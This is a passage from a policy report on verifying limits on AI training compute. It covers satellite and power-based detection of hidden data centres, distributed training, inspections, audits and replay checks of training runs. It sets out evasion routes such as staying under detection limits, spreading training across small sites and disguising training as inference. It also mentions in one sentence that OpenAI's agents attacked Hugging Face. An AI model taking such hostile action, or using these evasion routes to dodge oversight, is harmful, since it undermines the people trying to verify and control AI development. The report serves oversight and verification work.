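As of 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from 15% about a year earlier. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

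Coverage depends on news reports, permits and company statements, so it is also a poor measure of how well the method would find a secret site. Some lawful buildings are already hard to interpret from above. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack chips more densely.

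### How small a site can be

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10^26 operations, the Californian and New York threshold, would need about 32,500 of them for 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts. That is probably low. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowances for networking and cooling to Sastry and colleagues' figure of 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which excludes both, gives about 60 megawatts at full load.

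| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power with cooling | Likely cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 45 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 4.5 MW | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | under 0.5 MW | Small units like those of many shops and offices |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before each detection method stops working. It puts the limit for satellite images at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. A building with that many chips covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with that much cooling equipment stands out.

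A data centre with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on supermarkets and mid-sized offices. One with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones would take sharper pictures, but the equipment would still look ordinary, and a state could refuse to let them fly over its territory.

Electricity records can help find undeclared data centres, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check one by one, but that between 10,000 and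 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, which is unlikely if their own government is hiding the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A better classifier might find some of these, and intelligence agencies may already have one. But at 10^24 operations, the building has almost no external features for any classifier to recognise.

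Physical detection therefore suits a threshold of 10^26 but is of little use for enforcing the 10^24 threshold that some treaty drafts propose. The European threshold of 10^25 is also below the detection limit if a developer uses H100s for 90 days.

More efficient chips make undeclared data centres harder to find, because a site needs less power for the same amount of computing. A site with the computing power of 32,500 H100s would draw about 34 megawatts if its chips were as efficient as those in Abilene, assuming the ratio of 1.3 between total power and IT power given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It would draw almost 90 megawatts if it were only as efficient as Huawei's site in Horinger. For now, a secret Chinese project would therefore be easier to detect if it relied on domestic chips than if it used smuggled American ones.

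According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing power per megawatt at the largest sites has grown by about 40% a year. If this continues, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations will need less than 10 megawatts in three or four years. A developer could reach that level sooner by training for longer. Today, a year-long run of the same size would need 8,000 H100s and about 11 megawatts, but it would also give investigators more time to detect it.

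### Purchases, staff and spies

Trade and financial records can reveal chips even when nobody has found the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. If each of those chips matched an H100, a million could complete thirty simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days, so public records alone cannot rule out a secret frontier project. Sellers, banks and tax offices have information the public lacks, but their governments would have to share it.

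Workers can also reveal an undeclared site, since a large one needs electricians, network engineers, guards and researchers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to get information from people: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology and could start much sooner than verification devices attached to chips. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement to them.

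Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well these sources would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. To take invented numbers, if 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87% over the year (1 − 0.99^200) and about 40% over a 90-day run. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, the figure for the year falls to 18%. A government can choose loyal staff, tell most of them very little and threaten their families, and fear would affect all of them at once, so their chances of reporting would not be independent.

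Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into computers without the target state's consent. Their findings are harder to use in an international agreement, because other governments cannot easily check the evidence, and publishing it may expose the source.

Nobody appears to have published a data-based estimate of how likely a secret AI data centre is to be found within a given time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

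Nuclear monitoring is the obvious precedent. The International Monitoring System detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But a nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run produces steady heat in one building. Searching for a secret data centre is more like searching for a secret weapons laboratory. The success of those searches is harder to judge, because the public would not know about any laboratories that were missed.

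For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Chips are also closer than buildings to what an agreement is meant to control. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if an authority tracked every new chip, it would only have to search for hidden sites once, when an agreement began.

### Training across several sites

A search for large buildings can also miss a developer who splits training across several smaller sites. Distributed training lets sites share the work without exchanging updates to the model after every step. In its most common form, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of what has changed, average the changes and continue from the result.

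However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and their average is usually worse than the model a single cluster would have produced with the same number of operations. This gap tends to grow with the number of sites. A developer therefore needs more chips in total to reach the same quality.

Companies, including Google, are working on ways to spread a training run over several data centres, and they have lawful reasons to do so. A local grid may not be able to supply enough power for one enormous site, and a run spread over several sites can continue when one fails.

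Public experiments in low-communication training are still far below frontier scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters that matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also puts the run at 0.1% of frontier scale and points out that even this run used specialised AI chips.

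Ordinary phones and laptops are a much weaker substitute for data centres. Plan A, a proposal for an American and Chinese agreement on AI, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could secretly use that many devices. The estimate depends on today's stock of devices, and Plan A treats a large increase in device production as a risk.

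According to Rahman, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov concluded for Epoch AI in 2025 that linking frontier-scale data centres for distributed training was technically feasible. Their example connects 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and a combined power of 10 gigawatts. Such a network could get round the limits of local grids, but it would not help a developer hide, because each site would draw more than 400 megawatts on average, forty times the level at which satellite images become reliable.

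Sites too small to attract attention are a greater concern for enforcement. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, concludes that a developer could use small, unregistered sites to train models above existing legal thresholds, though it would cost more.

### Making distributed training harder to hide

Rahman recommends several remedies and rates how well each would work against states and against everyone else. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested the remedies against a real attempt.

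| Remedy | Against companies and other private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

A chip registry is more useful against distributed training than against a single secret cluster, because distributed training is less efficient and so requires more chips. Older chips that cannot report their location remain a gap, because a developer could combine them with newer ones.

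Adding a memory limit to registration rules would close a gap in how the rules define a cluster. Biden's executive order and later proposals measure clusters only by computing speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can hold. Rahman suggests requiring owners to register any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations would stay below this limit. A developer could still evade the rule, but would need to use more sites and accept a worse model.

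Spreading an operation across more sites also requires more people to install, repair and guard the equipment, which makes whistleblower programmes more effective. Rahman proposes modelling these on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls. American rewards are much less useful to an engineer in a secret state project abroad, who may have no safe way to claim them.

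Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to places that an authority suspects. Evidence from one small site could lead inspectors to the others. Since some distributed runs can continue after losing a site, Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. They would first need a reason to suspect those buildings, and satellite images would rarely provide one for sites this small.

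Rahman also rejects capping internet speeds, which would burden every household and business, and monitoring internet traffic, which would probably not work against a capable developer.

The case for the remedies depends partly on how well distributed training scales, which is uncertain. Rahman's simulator relies on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. It extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 operations. Distributed training might lose more quality at that scale than the small experiments suggest, or researchers might improve it, as they have repeatedly since 2019.

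Covenant-72B provides some support, because it performed better than several of the simulator's cautious assumptions, but it is a single run that used one two-hundredth of 10^26 operations. Public results also come only from developers who chose to announce them, so they cannot show whether anybody has already trained a larger model this way in secret.

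## Inspecting a declared data centre

Once an owner has declared a data centre, inspectors can go inside and check how many AI chips it holds, how they are connected, and what the operator has used them for, none of which satellites can show. Most of the work is simple. Inspectors count chips, read meters, compare records and ask questions. As of late 2026, no country appears to carry out such inspections. The audits that laws provide for or companies have promised so far cover a company's safety practices, and none clearly entitles the auditor to see how the company uses its chips.

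### A visit from start to finish

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections almost immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. In November 2024, they expected location checks that could withstand a hostile state to be at least two years away. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also recommends starting with simpler methods such as self-reporting. Together, the two works describe most parts of an inspection, but nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure at an AI data centre.

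Suppose an operator declares 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, in 2,048 servers. The declaration gives the site's address, the chips' owner and each chip's serial number. The declaration proves nothing by itself, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board stresses that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. But it commits the operator to specific claims that an inspector can disprove if they are false.

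The inspectors then look for the declared chips. They don't need to check all 16,384, because Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample against the registry. The chance of noticing that chips are missing is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(chips checked)

If 5% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. That 5% would be 819 chips, which would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. If only 1% are missing, the inspectors need a sample of 300 for the same confidence. The inspectors must choose the serial numbers themselves, and the operator must not know the choice in advance.

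Checking a sample of the declared chips shows whether any are missing, but not whether the building contains extra ones. To find those, inspectors have to walk through every room and count the servers. Labels are also easy to replace, as smugglers showed when they invented the brand "Sandkyan". Instead of relying on labels, an inspector could have a chip sign a random number with its secret key, as in a location check. Opening a server is slower and can interrupt a training run that depends on every chip, so operators would want inspectors to do this during maintenance.

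Next, the inspectors check that the network has no more fast links between groups of chips than the operator declared in its plan, since those links determine which chips can train one model together. They also look for fast connections to other buildings, because a site too small to train a frontier model by itself may be part of a larger cluster. A technician can add a cable in minutes, so these findings are reliable only while someone monitors the network switches.

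Inspectors can use power records to work out the maximum number of chips that could have been running. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, the declared H100s would draw about 23 megawatts at full load. If the meter shows an average of 30 megawatts, the extra 7 megawatts is enough for another 5,000 H100s, and the inspectors should ask what is using it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters that detect tampering and send signed readings to the inspectors, who could then follow consumption between visits, though the readings would not show what the chips are computing.

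It is also hard to tell training from inference by power use alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could make its training 20% slower so that it looked like inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic and lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. The two views are compatible if the Board is assuming an operator that cooperates, and Scher and Thiergart one that cheats.

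The operator's job logs should show which chips ran which job, for whom and for how long. Inspectors can use them for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which means adding up the chip-hours the operator can explain and checking whether the rest would be enough for a forbidden run. In a year, 16,384 chips provide 143 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 71 million at 40% utilisation, or 28 million at the chips' theoretical 16-bit peak. A cautious inspector would use the lower figure, so the operator would have to account for about 80% of the year's chip-hours. Under a cap of 10^25 operations, it would have to account for 98%.

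These shares apply to a single site. If an owner has ten sites and leaves 3 million chip-hours unexplained at each, the total is enough for 10^26 operations at peak speed, though combining the sites would lose some efficiency. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all of an owner's data centres. They also need technical checks on the computations themselves to establish that the logs are true.

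Inspectors can interview staff to learn things they can't learn from the equipment. They might ask technicians whether anyone has moved racks since the last visit, and ask engineers what the largest job of the month was for. If the answers contradict the logs, the inspectors know which records to examine more closely. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, and value them because people can speak about almost any claim, including how the developer trained a model. Interviews depend on staff being able to talk without their employer in the room.

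Before leaving, the inspectors put seals on the servers and install their own cameras facing the chips and network switches. The seals show whether anybody has opened a server, but do not prevent it. The cameras show whether anybody has removed, added or altered equipment. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors monitor the equipment entrances, using the fences and cameras that data centres already have. Based on judgement rather than trials, they estimate that chip registries and counts would take less than a year to introduce, monitored entrances less than two years, and tamper-evident seals and packaging one to five years.

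On later visits, the inspectors examine the seals, take a new sample of chips and compare the logs with what the cameras and meters recorded.

### Which chips inspectors can ignore

An authority cannot inspect every computer, so it has to decide which ones could contribute to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart would start with the definition of AI chips in American export controls. This definition excludes most ordinary processors and most graphics chips not intended for data centres, such as those in gaming computers.

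Having few chips is a less reliable reason to exclude a site. A site with 5,000 H100s would need about nineteen months to perform 10^26 operations, but could pass 10^25 in about two months. Several such sites could also train one model together, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Rahman's proposed registration threshold, equivalent to 16 H100s, would cover far more sites than inspectors could visit regularly. A practical system would probably register small sites and inspect only a sample of them.

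Scher and Thiergart found that some existing chips specialised for inference are too good at training for inspectors to safely ignore, although companies use so many of these chips that excluding them would make inspection easier. Even a chip that could only run models could do part of the work of reinforcement learning. Inspectors can ignore switched-off chips while a meter confirms that they are off, but an owner would rarely agree to leave them off for long, because idle chips earn no revenue.

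### Three checks called an audit

Companies and lawmakers use "audit" for chip inspections like the one above, but also for checks of a facility's security and of a company's safety practices. An operator can pass both the security and safety checks while running an undeclared training job.

A security auditor checks whether outsiders or disloyal staff could steal a model, sabotage its training or damage the hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards, including ISO 27001 and several from the US standards institute, NIST, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It finds that the standards work well for ordinary data centres but were not designed for this kind.

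Ordinary security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside the building, often too fast for standard monitoring tools. The networks that connect AI chips also lack points where such tools could inspect the traffic. The standards include little about protecting checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that developers save so that they can resume training after a fault. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model.

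These gaps also affect chip inspections, because the security logs that would show an inspector which chips had exchanged data may not exist. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding AI-specific rules to an established NIST standard and closely guarding the separate network that operators use to manage servers. That network can control many machines at once, so its records would also help an inspector check which servers were active.

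An audit of safety practices examines the developer rather than the data centre. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine how the company tests and protects its models, including those it uses only internally, and how it decides whether to release them.

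The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on what the company says and assesses the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require stronger evidence, and at AAL-4 the auditor should be able to rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

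The list of information that auditors should receive includes "compute allocation", meaning how a company divides its computing power among its projects. An auditor with this information could notice a large training run that the company had not mentioned. At AAL-1 or AAL-2, though, a company could still deliberately supply false figures, and the auditor would need independent evidence, such as a chip count or the cloud provider's bills, to expose them. Data-centre inspections and safety audits would therefore work best together, with inspectors establishing how much computing power exists and safety auditors examining how the company used it.

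### What exists or is promised in late 2026

None of the current arrangements provides for a data-centre audit.

| Arrangement | State in late 2026 | What outsiders check | Could they see chip use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | Compliance with the developer's safety framework and related duties | Perhaps, if the auditor needs the records for that purpose |
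| California AB 1405 | Signed | Nothing directly; it creates a registry of auditors | Not through the registry itself |
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | Whether internal controls and monitoring work | No stated right |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety, from inside the company | Possibly; the extent of access is unclear |
| Secure AI Development Act (S.5061) | Introduced in the Senate | Finished models before release | No |
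| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) | Introduced in the Senate | Electricity, water and other effects of large data centres | Only indirectly, through electricity use |

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and New York's laws. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks. A federal law like the original FRONTIER Act could still override this requirement.

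Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor receives all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report describes any significant departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

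The audit provisions in that version do not mention chips or data centres. An auditor could argue that it needs training records to judge how a company manages the risks of its unreleased models, but the company might disagree. A more basic gap is that the duty to hire an auditor applies only to developers above 10^26 operations, so a company that wrongly claims to be below the threshold has no auditor to correct it.

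California has chosen to regulate AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026, along with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analysed an earlier version, in which the standards applied to AI audits under any state statute. SB 53 does not require developers to be independently audited, so the registry will matter for frontier training mainly if California adds that requirement or developers hire registered auditors voluntarily.

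The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz published the full text on his blog, thezvi. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

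The external auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended. The text does not mention computing power, so the auditor has no stated right to a chip inventory or job logs. Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the largest AI data centres, attended but did not visibly sign. If a developer rents its chips, its auditor would need the owner's cooperation to check the developer's account against the machines. Mowshowitz expects the companies to follow the Accord because its steps are so basic. He also points out that OpenAI already had such a board committee before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the committee either was not told or failed to act.

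Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could see more than visiting inspectors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator with access to the software that assigns jobs to chips could see a large training run on the day it began. It is unclear whether either company will allow such access, and both could withdraw their voluntary pledges.

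Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). The agency would receive the model's parameters and the software needed to run it. It could test the model and offer advice, but could not block the release. The bill defines frontier models by their capabilities rather than by training compute, so it would cover small but powerful models that a compute threshold could miss. However, the agency would get access only after training is over, and might never get access to models that the developer doesn't release.

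According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), the same bill would set up an advisory committee whose recommendations would include how companies should secure access to models and laboratories. This provision is the closest the bill comes to data-centre security, and it covers best practices rather than inspections.

Warner's other bill would require data centres that need 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use, whether or not they run AI. That much electricity could power and cool about 18,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than six months. The published figures would help analysts estimate how many chips a site could run, and King & Spalding note that the bill would override confidentiality agreements that prevent this reporting. The bill's tax provisions would depend on whether at least 20% of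 a facility is used for AI, but it includes no method for calculating that share and doesn't distinguish training from inference.

The Secure AI Development Act had no co-sponsors from either party by August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). King & Spalding considered both bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

### Who pays, who is qualified and how often they come

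In Illinois, the company under audit pays the auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the audit provisions in the earlier text would let a developer choose its auditor and replace a critical one the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

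Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of all financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. According to BillTrack50, an early 2026 version of California's AB 1405 included one such waiting period, which barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. For example, every developer above a threshold could pay a fee to a public body, which would choose the auditor. A government could finance data-centre inspectors in the same way.

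There appears to be no reliable count of people qualified to audit frontier developers. The Illinois law requires auditors with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build this expertise. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly, without losing quality, among the most urgent challenges. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test AI models or certify products and might gain work from an audit requirement. This possible interest is a reason for some caution about the case for more audits, but hardly a reason to doubt that auditors are in short supply.

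Most of the work in a data-centre inspection suits electricians, network engineers and accountants, with a few AI specialists to read the job logs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose teams of ten visited each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database for a week, four times a year, and each team could make 40 visits a year. Ten teams, or 100 inspectors, would be enough. Even at $500,000 a year for each inspector, including travel and equipment, the cost would be $50 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $32 billion cost of Stargate Abilene alone. The estimate leaves out interruptions to the operators' work and inspections of the many smaller sites, which could cost much more.

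Inspecting often enough is the harder problem. A single unannounced visit at a random time of year has a 19% chance of falling within a 68-day training run like Llama's. With four random visits, the chance that at least one falls within the run is 56%, and with twelve it is 92%. Regular visits would be worse, since a developer that expected inspectors every three months could start the day after they left and finish three weeks before they returned. Colossus 2 could repeat the Llama run in less than 18 hours, so even twelve random visits a year would have only about a 2% chance of coinciding with it.

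Inspectors can't rely on catching a forbidden run in progress, so they need meters, cameras and logs that record continuously, and they visit mainly to check for tampering. An annual audit can also find a run that ended months earlier, but only if the records survive and the auditor is allowed to see them.

Brundage and colleagues warn that findings from audits of safety practices can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model, its software or how people use it changes. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically carry out a thorough review of slow-changing matters such as company governance, and an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. For a data centre, triggers for an extra review could include a delivery of new chips, a broken seal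 or an unexplained rise in power use.

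## Checking what the chips computed

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see whether they are pretraining a new model or serving customers. Both jobs use the same kind of arithmetic on the same machines, and the operator supplies the job logs. To check the workload independently, a verifier could rerun random parts of the declared work, record all traffic on the data centre's external network link, or require a mathematical proof of each result. Software that can check a chatbot's answers already exists, but nobody appears to have verified a frontier training run in any of these ways.

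### Four checks and six layers

Baker and colleagues distinguish a prover, which has to show that it follows the rules, from a verifier, which checks. The prover may be a company or a whole country. It declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for, and the verifier then has to establish four things:

- the declared workloads really ran as declared;
- those workloads complied with the rules;
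- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- the prover has no undeclared clusters large enough to matter.

"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so the framework does not aim to detect small jobs. Registries and searches for hidden sites deal with undeclared clusters. Judging whether a workload complied requires a testable rule, and writing good rules is a separate problem. Workload verification therefore has to establish only whether the declared work is real and whether the chips did anything else.

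A prover that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If a system catches 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, the prover will build a hidden cluster. The system's real detection rate is therefore about 20%, and raising the 95% to 99% would barely change it.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks alone. Three of the layers rely on people and share one row in the table.

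| Layer | Source of evidence | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they processed | Limited versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange | Needs new devices, and nobody has solved the analysis |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and a secure cluster reruns samples of the work | Could fit existing chips, but several technical problems are unsolved |
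| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | People reveal violations, or agencies discover them | Could start with little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear |

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect a determined state to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They do not say how many years the layers will take. Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of a workload, but they have a poor record. According to Intel, 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. A flaw in the hardware itself may be impossible to fix without replacing the chip.

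Several layers of verification are better than one if they fail independently. For illustration, if two independent layers each catch 70% of violations, together they catch 91%. If the same tricks defeat both, together they still catch only 70%. Whistleblower programmes are a useful addition to technical layers because a state needs engineers to tamper with monitoring equipment, and any of them might report it.

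### Replaying a sample of the training run

Replay works like an auditor's spot check. The developer fixes its records in advance so that it can't change them later, and the verifier then recalculates a few entries. Baker and colleagues base their version on earlier research, including 2023 papers by Yonadav Shavit and by Choi and colleagues. For a training run, the procedure is roughly:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the code and the data it used between them.
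2. It calculates a hash of each file and sends the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The developer has now committed itself to its records without revealing them.
3. The verifier picks segments of the run at random. A segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next.
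4. The developer supplies the files for those segments, and the verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
5. A secure computer starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The files contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so neither side would let the other handle the last two steps alone. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The verifier supplies the machines and guards them against tampering. The developer supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building, which could be as little as a pass-or-fail result.

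Suppose Meta had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps while training Llama 3.1 405B. The planned 1.2 million steps would give 12,000 segments, and a verifier that replayed 1% of them would rerun 120. If 300 segments were false, each would have a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Those 300 segments make up 2.5% of the run, or a little under 10^24 FLOP. If only 30 segments were false, the chance of detection would fall to 26%. Small falsifications can therefore go unnoticed, but they hide less computing.

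Replaying 1% of a run takes about 1% of its compute. For Llama that would be 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 164 H100s could perform in the 68 days that the main cluster needed for the whole run. Storing 12,000 copies of Llama's parameters, at 810 gigabytes each, would take almost 10 petabytes, and a replay also needs the running averages that the training software uses to adjust its corrections. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would reduce the storage to a tenth, but the same 1% of compute would then cover only 12 longer segments, and the chance of catching a run that was 2.5% false would fall from 95% to 26%.

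A successful replay shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next. It does not quite prove that the developer did the training, because someone might construct records that replay correctly without doing it. Choi and colleagues therefore add constraints that are hard to satisfy without real training. For example, the initial parameters and the order of the data must be verifiably random, so the developer can't choose them to suit a false record. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was just trained on, as real models usually do.

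Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful. But researchers have tested them in only a few experiments, and no theory yet guarantees that they would stop a new kind of deception. The verifier would also have to examine the developer's code, since a replay is convincing only if the code really performs training.

Reinforcement learning makes replay harder because the model generates its own training material as it learns, so nobody can fix the order of that material in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the material, which would probably mean replaying some inference too. The defences are weakest for this kind of training, and developers are putting a growing share of compute into it.

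### Why honest replays differ

Even an honest developer can fail a replay that requires identical results. Computers round to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the result of the previous one, so differences can build up. A different type of chip may also round differently.

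Software can force the chips to calculate in a fixed order, though this may slow them down. Baker and colleagues think the slowdown would be small for inference. For training, the verifier may have to accept small differences and set a limit that honest developers can meet without letting dishonest ones pass. In some training experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, which is encouraging, but nobody appears to have shown this for a frontier run on thousands of chips.

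Rounding can also change a chatbot's answer. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. A verifier that compared only the text might accuse an honest provider of using another model.

Activation-DiFR, a method from the research and mentoring programme MATS, deals with this by compressing the model's intermediate results into short fingerprints, which a verifier can compare with those from its own copy of the model. In tests, two tokens of output were enough to detect that a provider had stored the model's parameters in only 4 bits each, a common way to save money. The method's AUC was above 0.999, meaning that, given one genuine output and one from the compressed model, it would rank them correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A verifier can therefore recognise a compressed copy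 of a known model despite rounding differences, but can't use this test to find out whether the provider's other chips were training a new model.

### Accounting for the remaining chip time

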